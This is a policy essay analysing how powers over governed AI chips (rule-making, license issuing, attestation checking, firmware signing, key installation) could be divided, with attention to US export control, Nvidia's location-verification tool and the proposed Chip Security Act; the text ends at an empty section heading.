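# Dividing Rule-Setting, License Issuance and Attestation Checking for Governed AI Chips

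## The separate powers over an AI chip and the reasons to divide them

A governed AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models that reports on itself, or limits its own operation, under rules set by someone other than its owner. Most interest in these chips comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to some countries through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, but export rules give BIS no technical means of checking where a chip goes after the sale. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early case for governed chips when smuggling had already begun. A chip that could prove which country it was in, or that stopped working when nobody renewed its permission to run, would be harder to divert. Some writers want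 to use the same mechanisms for treaties, so that rival states could check each other's AI training without learning each other's secrets.

Much of this has yet to be put into practice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts twenty proposed mechanisms by readiness. He rates software that locates a chip by timing its replies as a near-term prospect, but licensing that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chip as still needing research and development.

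Whoever writes the rules for a governed AI chip, signs its permissions or judges its reports gains some control over a machine that another party paid for. This would be true even if the chip resisted every attack, including tampering by its owner, which is the chief worry of engineers working on these chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a sealed enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules on the AI chip. They leave open who would set those rules, with options ranging from the owner alone to a quorum of states (a required number of named states that must all sign). They concede that whoever has that power "can also very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices".

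### Signatures, roots of trust, attestation and licenses

A digital signature depends on two linked numbers, a private key that its holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, the holder's software combines the message with the private key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A successful check shows only that someone with access to the private key signed these exact words. The words may be false, the signer may have lacked the authority to sign them, or a thief may have copied the key.

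When a chip powers up, a small program in permanent memory runs first. It takes a fingerprint of the next program and hands control to it, and that program does the same for the one after. No earlier program can check the first one, so outsiders have to take somebody's word for it, usually the manufacturer's. Engineers call such a component a root of trust. On Nvidia's H100, a data-center AI chip, Ansari describes a root of trust based on keys fused into the silicon at manufacture and startup code that accepts only firmware (the chip's low-level software) with a valid signature. The private key that makes those signatures is the firmware key.

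An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware, settings or location. The verifier, the party that checks the attestation, first sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip measures its firmware and settings, adds the random number, and signs the bundle with its private identity key. The verifier then checks the signature and confirms that the random number is the one it sent, which prevents anyone from replaying an old response. It also compares the measurements with expected values and reports the result. The random number shows only that the signature is recent, so the measurements may be older.

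A chip's location can be checked in the same way, by timing its reply. A server in a known place sends the challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after ten milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes combining several such servers to narrow the area. Network congestion and indirect routing make the estimate less precise, though, and Petrie and colleagues expect the method to reveal little more than the country. The method also requires the identity key to stay inside the chip. Otherwise, an owner could copy the key into a second chip, keep that chip at home to answer the challenges, and send the first abroad.

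A license travels in the other direction. It is a signed, usually time-limited message without which the chip will not run, or will not run certain workloads, and the party that decides on requests and signs the licenses is the issuer. The chip stores the issuer's public key where the owner cannot alter it, and it slows down or stops when its license runs out. Expiry does the real work here. Petrie and colleagues point out that a remote "stop" command would be useless, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block it. (An export license, the legal permission to ship the chip, is a different thing altogether.)

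### Seven powers

Running such a system takes at least seven kinds of act, and a different party could perform each.

1. Making the rules. A legislature, or a regulator to which it has delegated authority, decides what the chips may do and where.
2. Signing the policy. Chips and servers cannot apply a statute, so someone turns it into machine-readable rules, the policy, and the policy signer's signature makes them valid. There is discretion in the translation: a law can require that a chip stay in a given country, but the policy has to fix how many milliseconds of delay count as proof.
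3. Issuing licenses. The issuer grants or refuses each request.
4. Checking attestation. The verifier compares a chip's statements with expected values and reports what it finds.
5. Acting on violations. Someone decides what follows from a bad report, which could be a phone call, a refused renewal or the loss of an export license.
6. Signing firmware. The holder of the firmware key decides what low-level software the chip will accept.
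7. Installing identity keys. At the factory, someone gives each chip the private key with which it will sign its attestations and records the public key that matches.

The familiar way to divide the work, borrowed from constitutional government, is for one body to make the rules, a second to issue licenses under them, and a third to check compliance. Several proposals divide it less. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a central authority, which could be a national regulator or a treaty body, both sets each chip's computing quota and issues the licenses. CNAS says the license would come from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)" and appears to treat the choice as a detail. O'Gara and colleagues recognize the choice but class it as a policy question for others to settle.

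Yet the three-part division would be incomplete even if everyone adopted it, because it assumes that the chip itself behaves as intended. Software on the chip checks the license and takes the measurements, so a party that can replace the software can change what a license allows and what the measurements show. That party may also be able to shut the chips down. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install a firmware update about every three months to keep operating. Under that rule, a firmware signer could halt the chips by ceasing to publish updates, just as an issuer could by ceasing to renew licenses.

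The identity key is easier to overlook. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to install one. In the first, a factory machine generates the key and copies it into the chip. The key then exists unencrypted outside the chip at some point, and a copy may survive. Anyone who has the copy can sign attestations in that chip's name from any computer. In the second, which is better, the chip generates the key itself and never releases the private half. The factory must still record the right public key, and an insider who adds a public key of their own can sign any attestation they like for a chip that doesn't exist. The verifier can't detect either fraud from the signatures, even if it is honest and carefully audited. A regulator could take over the first five powers and still depend on the vendor, the company that designs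 and sells the chip, for the truth of everything it learns.

### How the internet's attestation architecture divides the work

Network engineers faced a simpler version of this problem when deciding which machines to let onto a network. RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, sets out the common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023 as an informational document, so it is not binding. It defines seven roles, which map onto governed chips roughly as follows.

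| Role in RFC 9334 | What the role supplies | Likely holder for governed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence: claims about itself | The chip |
| Verifier | Attestation results, after appraising the evidence | The verifier |
| Relying party | A decision that uses those results | The issuer |
| Endorser | A statement vouching for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The vendor |
| Reference value provider | Expected values, such as the fingerprint of approved firmware | The vendor |
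| Verifier owner | The policy for appraising evidence | The policy signer |
| Relying party owner | The policy for appraising results | Whoever sets the conditions for a license |

The last two rows matter most for dividing power. Different parties can write and run the test for evidence, and different parties can also set and apply the rules for the decision that follows. A regulator could therefore write the checking policy and leave the vendor to run the servers without needing a new architecture.

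The architecture also separates establishing facts from deciding what to do about them. Birkholz and colleagues note that a company may want to admit only the healthy laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. Similarly, an AI chip can be genuine and run the right firmware even though BIS never cleared it for export to its present owner. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model of licensing for AI agents, takes this separation further. It limits attestation to quantities that hardware can meter, such as operations or running time, and leaves the governing authority to determine whether anyone was harmed. That seems right for export control too, because a chip can supply evidence of where it is but not of whether its owner meant to break the law.

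RFC 9334 does not require any of these separations. One organization may hold several roles, in any combination, and Birkholz and colleagues leave implementers to determine whether the security properties still hold when roles are combined. The document also has no role for the firmware signer. It covers endorsements and reference values, the two inputs that normally come from the manufacturer, in less detail than the rest because both were outside the working group's charter at the time. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a later draft that fills in some of the detail. The published architecture is therefore most useful for splitting the verifier's job and least useful for limiting the vendor.

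### Separation of duties and its price

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete or conceal it alone. Bookkeepers did this long before computers existed by having one clerk order goods and another pay for them. Computer security has two versions of this principle.

The first reason to divide the powers dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They credit Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different organizations can hold the keys. Once they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

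In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a paper that applied bookkeeping's separation of duties to computer security. They compared military security, which stresses secrecy, with commercial security, where the greater fear is a falsified record. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which records a meeting held that October in response to the paper, summarizes their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions (people change data only through approved procedures) and an audit trail.

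Putting two keys on one lock forces two parties to agree to the same act, as when a regulator and a vendor must both sign a license. Dividing a task into steps gives each party a different act, so one party's records can reveal, for example, that the other issued a license with no request or no attestation on file. Neither version helps if the parties collude.

Both cause delays. If a supervisor enters a payment voucher when no second supervisor is in the building, the supervisor and the supplier both have to wait. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories and added delay among the open problems for training runs that several governments would have to approve jointly, and notes that nobody has built a prototype.

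Dividing the powers also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a failure. In one common arrangement, the chip sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and presents it to the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways this can fail: the evidence does not satisfy the verifier's policy, the result does not satisfy the relying party's policy, or the verifier is unreachable. In each case, the owner sees a chip that will not run. The issuer can blame the verifier, the verifier can blame the vendor's expected values, and the vendor can blame the owner's network. More parties also mean more software, whereas another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is to keep protection mechanisms as small and simple as possible.

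Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, refusing access by default, fits governed chips badly. They reason that people notice a mistaken refusal quickly, while a mistaken permission may go unnoticed for years. This is sound advice for a file on a shared computer, but if it is applied to licenses, a broken server at the issuer stops every chip whose license runs out before the repair. Saltzer and Schroeder count unauthorized denial of use as a security violation, but by "unauthorized" they mean against the wishes of the person who controls the information. A governed chip has an owner and a regulator, whose wishes may conflict, so the definition does not determine whose refusal is the violation. They offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and judging a design for governed chips requires a more specific list of things that must not happen.

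### A cloud provider with 10,000 chips

In a hypothetical case, a cloud provider outside the United States has bought 10,000 AI chips from an American vendor under a BIS export license that requires the chips to stay in the provider's country. Each chip also needs its own 30-day license. To renew it, the chip must attest to its identity and firmware and answer timed challenges from servers in and around the country. The verifier reports whether the chip passed, and the issuer signs the next license or declines to. The servers and networks that carry these messages belong to a separate party, the operator, unless one of the others also fills that role. The provider's customers have paid for computing time and will leave if it stops.

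Spread evenly, the renewals come to about 333 a day, or some 122,000 a year. No official can consider each one, so software will decide nearly all of them, and the people who configure the software and those who handle its exceptions will have the discretion. Exceptions will arise regularly. If the verifier wrongly failed one check in a thousand, about ten compliant chips would fail in every 30-day cycle, and someone would have to decide whether those failures were errors or the start of a smuggling operation.

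### Six abuses

To judge any division of powers over these chips, a designer can consider six abuses and ask which party could commit each one alone and who else would find out. Forged licenses and false clean reports harm the public by letting the provider evade the public's rules. Selective denial, false accusation and mass shutdown harm the provider and its customers, and a secret rule change can harm either side. A designer who thinks only about smugglers is likely to choose short licenses and a single strong issuer, which makes evasion hard but leaves the provider dependent on that issuer.

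In a *secret rule change*, someone alters the policy that the chips, the issuer or the verifier apply, and the people bound by it cannot see the change. For example, someone might lower the maximum accepted reply time from twelve milliseconds to eight. Part of the fleet would then fail, even though the statute has not changed and each refusal looks routine. The policy signer could do this, and so could an operator with access to the verifier's configuration if the verifier loads policies without checking who signed them.

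*Selective denial* means refusing a license, or a service the chip needs to get one, to an owner who meets the published rules. Petrie and colleagues observe that a general ruleset is normally the same for everyone, so the people who write it have little power over any particular company, whereas licenses and location checks can single out one device. Parties other than the issuer can also deny selectively. Whoever runs the timing servers could stop answering the provider's chips, which would then fail their location checks without a formal refusal. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips could hide their identities from the servers, but acknowledge that an authority could respond by ignoring anonymous requests.

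A *forged license* lets a chip run without the issuer's approval. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats forgery by unauthorized parties as a key enforcement risk. The signature check is a strong defense against outsiders, but it cannot stop an employee with access to the issuer's signing key, because that employee's forgeries carry valid signatures. Only a separate record of approvals, kept by someone else, would reveal such a forgery.

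A verifier issues a *false clean report* when it passes a chip that broke the rules, either because the verifier is corrupt or because it has been deceived. For example, a provider with copies of 500 chips' identity keys from the factory could ship the chips across the border and have ordinary computers answer the verifier's challenges from the old address.

A *false accusation* is a report of a breach that did not happen, and it can occur without anyone lying. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if slow replies leave a forbidden location possible, regulators could assume the worst. That is sensible against smugglers, but it also means that a week of network congestion can count as evidence against an honest provider. Even after the congestion clears, the provider may lose its export license as well as its next renewal because of the recorded violation.

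The last abuse, *mass shutdown*, stops all or most of the fleet. If the issuer stopped signing licenses and the expiry dates were evenly spread, the provider would lose 333 chips a day, half its fleet in 15 days and all of it in 30. If every license expired on the same date, it would lose the whole fleet at once. An accident could cause this as easily as a political decision. Ansari regards the main objection to remote disabling as political, because it creates a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will not accept. Petrie and colleagues propose, as a partial remedy, a baseline ruleset that lets a chip keep doing small-scale or pre-approved work without any license, which they compare to a bill of rights. But if no authority can take the baseline away, none can reliably force owners to install a corrected version either, so a loophole in it could stay open for as long as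 the chips last.

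## Listing who holds each power today

To work out who could commit these abuses, a designer first has to find out who holds each power, which statutes only partly establish. In the United States, BIS holds most of the legal powers over AI chips abroad. Nvidia holds most of the technical powers over its own chips, largely because it designed them. Other vendors are in a similar position, but Nvidia is the one Congress has been questioning about smuggling. The table shows who holds each power as of December 5, 2026.

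| Power | Holder | Legal basis | Who can overrule the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the rules | Congress, and BIS under authority that Congress delegated | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Congress, by a new statute; the president, within the executive branch |
| Signing the policy | Nobody for the export rules; Nvidia chooses the settings of its own software | None | BIS, which can decline to rely on the software's results |
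| Issuing licenses | Nobody (BIS issues export licenses only) | None | No holder to overrule |
| Checking attestation | Nvidia, or a customer using Nvidia's tools | Contract | BIS, which can audit and reach its own view |
| Acting on violations | BIS, and the Justice Department for crimes; Nvidia can refuse further sales | The 2018 act; for Nvidia, its freedom to choose customers | Courts, in a prosecution |
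| Signing firmware | Nvidia | None specific; Nvidia holds the key | Nobody directly; Congress could regulate it |
| Installing identity keys | Nvidia and its manufacturers | None specific; they make the chips | Nobody directly; Congress could regulate it |

A list based only on statutes would omit the last two rows, because no official appointed Nvidia to sign firmware or install keys. Officials also lack the technical means to reverse what Nvidia does with them.

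### Nvidia's attestation services

Nvidia offers attestation mainly for confidential computing, in which a chip processes a customer's data without letting the server's owner read it. Suppose a bank rents a GPU (a graphics processing unit, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) from a cloud company. Before sending any data, the bank wants evidence that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. The chip signs a report of its measurements, and Nvidia's online service checks the signature against the certificate Nvidia issued for that chip. The service also confirms that Nvidia has not revoked the certificate, compares the measurements with the expected values Nvidia publishes, and returns a signed result. The bank can run the comparison on its own computer instead, but it still relies on Nvidia for the certificates and expected values.

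In RFC 9334's terms, Nvidia is the endorser, the reference value provider and often the verifier. It is also the verifier owner, because it writes the default policy for appraising the evidence, and it holds the firmware key. Only the relying party, here the bank, is independent of Nvidia.

This arrangement suits the bank well enough, because the bank is worried about the cloud company and Nvidia has little reason to lie on that company's behalf. Export control changes Nvidia's incentives, because the check now concerns whether one of its own customers has broken the rules. If the result is bad, Nvidia could lose that customer and draw attention to how it vetted them.

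Checking a chip's location would need little new hardware. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, cites Nvidia's documentation as evidence that its processors already contain the necessary key. The article also describes a successful demonstration of timed replies on H100 chips.

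### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's location-checking tool began as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters story carried by The Standard, describes an optional update that customers would install themselves. The update would use the chips' confidential computing features and delays in network communication to indicate which country a chip was in. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had not formally confirmed at the time that the software could locate chips.

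On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI computing. Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits" and said it now covers over 100,000 data-center GPUs.

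That figure counts chips the tool already covers, and the company did not say what share belongs to foreign neoclouds. For scale, *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund page advocating for the bill, cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

Monitoring neoclouds also misses firms that resell chips without ever switching them on, because they have no fleet to monitor. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after shipment, which may catch some of these cases, but it conducts those visits itself.

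The cloud provider with 10,000 chips in the earlier example would fall under the new requirement if renting out AI computing were its main business. It would install the software, see the identity and location of its chips, and have results to show BIS in an audit. It would keep day-to-day control of the servers, so it could switch the software off, though the gap might be visible afterward.

Nvidia would control the software's design, the expected values and the firmware beneath it. It could also refuse to sell the provider more chips. BIS would have the legal powers, including over future export licenses, but Nvidia described no live feed to the agency. Based on the announcement, BIS would see what an audit found.

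Nvidia left out most of what an assessor would want to know. It gave no start date or error rate, and it did not say how many missed replies count as a failure, what happens to a customer who refuses, or how much of each customer's data reaches Nvidia. It also did not say whether a customer whose chip goes missing must tell BIS at once or only keep a record for the next audit. Some of these settings, such as the accepted reply time, amount to policy in the sense of the table's second row, and an outsider who saw only the final result could not tell if Nvidia changed them.

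Nvidia has added checks of its own. On November 17 it created a board committee on national security and export controls, which will meet at least quarterly and retain outside experts. The November 30 announcement added a chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board, though Nvidia had yet to fill the post. The committee and the officer may well catch an employee who approves a suspicious order, but they answer to the company that makes the sale, and Nvidia has not promised to publish what they find.

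### The duties in the Chip Security Act

Nvidia can drop or change the Fleet Intelligence requirement at any time. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 alongside a companion bill in the House, would make some kind of check a legal requirement. Under the original text, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Rep. Huizenga's office, Commerce would have had 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips.

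The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a longer and looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clauses. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, so the quotations are more reliable than the commentary. Commerce, consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

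The definition of a mechanism includes both timed pings and periodic on-site audits of the buyer. Another draft, on file with the House Rules Committee, adds periodic certification by a company headquartered in the United States, if Commerce accepts that the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. An American cloud provider could then vouch for its own data centers overseas. According to Rehman, any one of about four options would be enough, and Commerce would choose which. The act could therefore take full effect without any chip having to sign an attestation.

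Companies would have to report, but what triggers a report has changed between versions. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a supporter's summary from early March, describes mandatory reporting of "credible information" about potential diversion. In the committee text that Rehman quotes, companies would have to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. Evidence of tampering would also trigger a report.

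The difference is large for an honest data center. A long network outage isn't evidence of smuggling, but it could leave a chip's location unconfirmed. The company might then have to report the outage to BIS under the second wording but not the first. The second wording makes it harder for a company to ignore a chip that has stopped responding, but it also leads to more false accusations. Much would depend on how long Commerce considers reasonable.

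An August 2025 amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2025) requires export license holders to report. The March clause does not specify who must report, so Commerce would have to choose among the vendor, the exporter and the data center when it writes the rule. BIS would receive the reports, and FDD Action notes that the bureau would also gain authority to enforce the security requirements.

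Commerce could also keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip the act covers. It would have to assess stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment, and it could require them up to two years after finishing that assessment. If the president signed the act in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and any stronger ones perhaps not until December 2030.

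The act is not yet law. Supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and needed only Scott's approval.

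Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's prospects look good. But as of December 4 the negotiators had not released the final text, which may differ from the March version. Faisal also recalls that Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House backing, to strip a similar chip measure from that year's defense bill.

### The case for company control and the industry's objections

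Supporters of the act present the vendor's central role as an advantage. CAIS Action Fund calls the proposed system a "company-controlled process", in which companies hold the location data and notify the government only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Agencies would get no real-time feed. The group contrasts this with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read private messages. It also argues that chip operators already record data more sensitive than location, such as power use, which can reveal when a company is training a model.

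The group also argues that location checks would help chip sales, because the government could approve more exports to trusted countries. If it cannot tell where chips go, it has to block sales to whole regions or put up with smuggling. For data centers with no outside network connection, audits or certifications could replace pings.

The bill provides that nobody may read the act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group overstates this clause when it claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the clause, Commerce could not cite the act as grounds for demanding a remote shutdown, but a vendor could still build a kill switch voluntarily, and a later law could require one.

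CAIS Action Fund also weakens its own case for company control. It argues that the industry resists the bill because companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up, and it quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as saying that they "turn a blind eye" to smuggling. If that is right, it is a reason for someone other than the companies to check the results.

Nvidia's own statements support that worry. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", though Transformer pointed to several investigations that had found some. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.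 Even if the earlier remark was honest, a company that did not know about the smuggling is hardly a better sole verifier than one that did.

The chip industry objects to the bill on other grounds. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any mandate. They warned that the tracking requirements could cost too much and still miss their goals. The industry also fears that foreign buyers who distrust a tracked American chip may turn to Huawei. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's products.

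Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, adds that smugglers could route location pings through proxy networks or disable them. The proxy objection is weak against timed replies, because a proxy adds delay and so can make a chip seem farther from the server but never nearer, as long as the identity key stays inside the chip. The disabling objection is stronger, since an owner can always unplug a chip, and someone must then decide how to interpret the missing replies. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, also expects the costs and false alarms to fall mostly on law-abiding firms.

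The accuracy of location checks is also open to dispute. CAIS Action Fund puts it at about 50 miles. Light travels 50 miles and back in roughly half a millisecond, so that accuracy would require a timing server close to the data center and a network that adds almost no delay. Checking which country a chip is in needs much less precision and would be enough for most export rules.

### The report that Nvidia privately called the measures feasible

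In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That November, several outlets repeated a contrary claim from an article that MIT Technology Review published on November 12, under a headline that begins "Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling".

The headline is more certain than the evidence warrants. According to a summary of the article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the source is an interview with Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill. Foster recalled that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this account. The claim therefore rests on one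 witness with an interest in the bill, although Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, was well placed to understand the answer.

Nvidia's announcement 18 days later made his testimony less important, because the company can hardly maintain that location-verification software is impossible while requiring customers to use its own. The method has not been publicly tested against an owner who is trying to defeat it, so the trade groups' request for evidence is reasonable on that point.

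### Commerce's November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese developer who gets around the export rules by renting a chip in Singapore and training a model on it over the internet, because the chip never moves. Senator Scott raised reports of this practice in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand when he opened the December 3 hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

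BIS had addressed part of the problem on November 16 with a 132-page rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule adds restrictions on sending AI chips to data centers in the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also requires new export licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees an above-normal risk of diversion. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain the licenses, or until mid-February 2027 if the count starts from the announcement.

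The rule also adds a new requirement that data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. A chip's attestation cannot show who owns the company renting the chip, so BIS relies on paperwork and on private companies that earn money from the customers they investigate, which is the same conflict of interest that Nvidia has.

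BIS acted alone, which matters for the first row of the table. It issued an "interim final rule" under the 2018 act, a form that let it skip the usual advance notice and public comment. The rule change was fast but not secret, because anyone can read the text. Congress may soon want more say over individual decisions. Faisal reports that another bill headed for the defense package would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licenses for advanced chips.

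The legal authority to control remote use may be less secure. In its November 30 announcement, Nvidia promised to apply Commerce's "new remote access rules" worldwide and also backed legislation to authorize them. That suggests some doubt about whether an act written for exports covers customers who only use the chips remotely.

### The powers that nobody exercises

Nobody in the United States issues run-time licenses for AI chips. BIS decides whether a chip may leave the country or change hands abroad, and after that the chip needs no further permission to run. In the example of the 10,000 chips, a failed location check today would not immediately interrupt the customers' jobs, though BIS might investigate and Nvidia might refuse the provider's next order.

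Foster has wanted to change this since at least 2025, when he told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules that would stop chips from booting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. He later cosponsored the Chip Security Act, which has no such requirement. According to Newsroom America, he now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs. If Congress passed it, someone would have to take on issuing those licenses.

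No one holds the role of policy signer either. BIS publishes its rules as legal prose, and no agency translates them into signed instructions that a chip or verifier could apply. No independent body checks attestations for export control, although the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has proposed a third-party operator.

An inventory should distinguish unused powers from powers that nobody has. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches, and no evidence here contradicts it. But Nvidia holds the firmware signing key, so it could in principle release firmware that won't run without a license, and the chips would accept the signature as valid. Owners could decline to install it, unless Nvidia tied it to something they needed, such as a security fix or continued support. No US law currently assigns Nvidia the decision to release such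 firmware or requires anyone else to approve it.

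## Assigning the power to make rules

If someone filled the vacant role of policy signer, even a simple export rule would pass between several parties before it affected a chip, and at each stage someone would have to decide something the previous document left open. The cloud provider with 10,000 chips is bound by one such rule, which requires it to keep the chips in its country.

### From the statute to the chip

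The power to make export rules starts with Congress, which passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the executive branch control the export of sensitive goods, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. It sets out the purposes of these controls, chiefly national security and foreign policy, and leaves most of the detail to others.

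BIS supplies much of that detail. Its regulations list the chips and destinations that need an export license. Each license adds terms for a particular buyer, in this case the location rule and the 30-day check.

An engineer then writes the policy file. The file must include the coordinates of the border, a list of approved timing servers, the longest acceptable reply time, the number of attempts allowed, an instruction for handling chips that do not answer, a version number, and start and end dates. The policy signer signs it once it is written.

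The chip receives only a license, not the rules behind it, and the vendor's engineers decide what happens if the license expires without a replacement. The chip could halt in the middle of a calculation, finish the current job, or drop to a fraction of its speed. If the engineers add a three-day grace period so that a network fault does not ruin a long job, a smuggled chip with a 30-day license runs for 33 days.

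| Document | Who decides | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | The purposes of control and the transactions it covers |
| Regulation and export license | BIS | The chips, the country and the 30-day check |
| Policy file | The policy signer | The time limit, the number of attempts and the meaning of silence |
| Firmware | The vendor | What the chip does when its license runs out |

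### Discretion in the policy file

Suppose the timing server is 1,200 kilometers from the nearest border. Light covers that distance and back in eight milliseconds, so a valid reply within that time proves that the chip is inside the country. A limit of twelve milliseconds would admit a chip 1,800 kilometers away, which could be 600 kilometers over the border. The eight-millisecond limit seems to match the rule more closely, but it can also reject chips that are inside the country. If congestion delays one in fifty of their replies beyond eight milliseconds, and each chip gets one attempt, 200 of the provider's chips will fail in every 30-day cycle.

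The engineer could solve this by raising the limit to twelve milliseconds, but that would let some smuggled chips through. Or the engineer could keep the limit at eight, allow several attempts and count only the fastest. That would weaken security almost not at all, because extra attempts cannot make a distant chip look nearer. With three attempts and independent delays, about one honest chip a year would fail. Real congestion lasts for a while, so the attempts would have to be hours or days apart for the delays to be independent. Each solution changes one line of the file, and a lawyer comparing the file with the regulation probably wouldn't object to either.

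The word "cluster" is even more open to interpretation. Suppose BIS also forbids the provider to rent any foreign customer a cluster of more than 8,000 chips, and the provider keeps 5,000 chips in each of two buildings a few kilometers apart. The provider could rent both buildings to one foreign customer if the policy file defines a cluster by building, but not if it defines a cluster by fast network connections, which would make the two buildings a single cluster of 10,000 chips. The file could instead count the chips working on a single job, but then a customer could split a training run into two jobs that exchange results every few minutes.

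The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a chip export rule that has since lapsed, asked some exporters for the combined performance of all chips used in a cluster "once the cluster is complete". This covers how to add up the chips, but it doesn't settle where one cluster ends and the next begins, or when a data center that keeps growing is complete.

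Errors in translating policy into code are common in other fields. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, describes how programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's system for deciding welfare and food-stamp claims. Nobody had voted for those rules, but caseworkers applied them because the computer system did.

BIS should therefore own the policy file, even if the vendor's engineers help to draft it. Before anyone signs the file, at least one lawyer and one engineer who did not help write it should compare it with the regulation. Worked cases would help these reviewers most, and BIS could publish them with the regulation. They could include cases such as a chip that answers once in 7.9 milliseconds and twice in 15, a chip that is silent for a week, and two linked buildings with 5,000 chips each. The regulation would state the right result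 for each case, and anyone could run the file to check whether it produces that result.

Owners should also be able to test a new file on their own fleets before it takes effect. The provider would then discover the 200 failures in a test, and BIS would learn that its time limit was unworkable before any customer lost a job. Some details, such as the schedule of surprise checks, would help smugglers if BIS published them, so an inspector or a court would have to examine those in private. But if a change alters which chips pass, BIS should have to announce it as a change to the rule.

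### What Congress should settle itself

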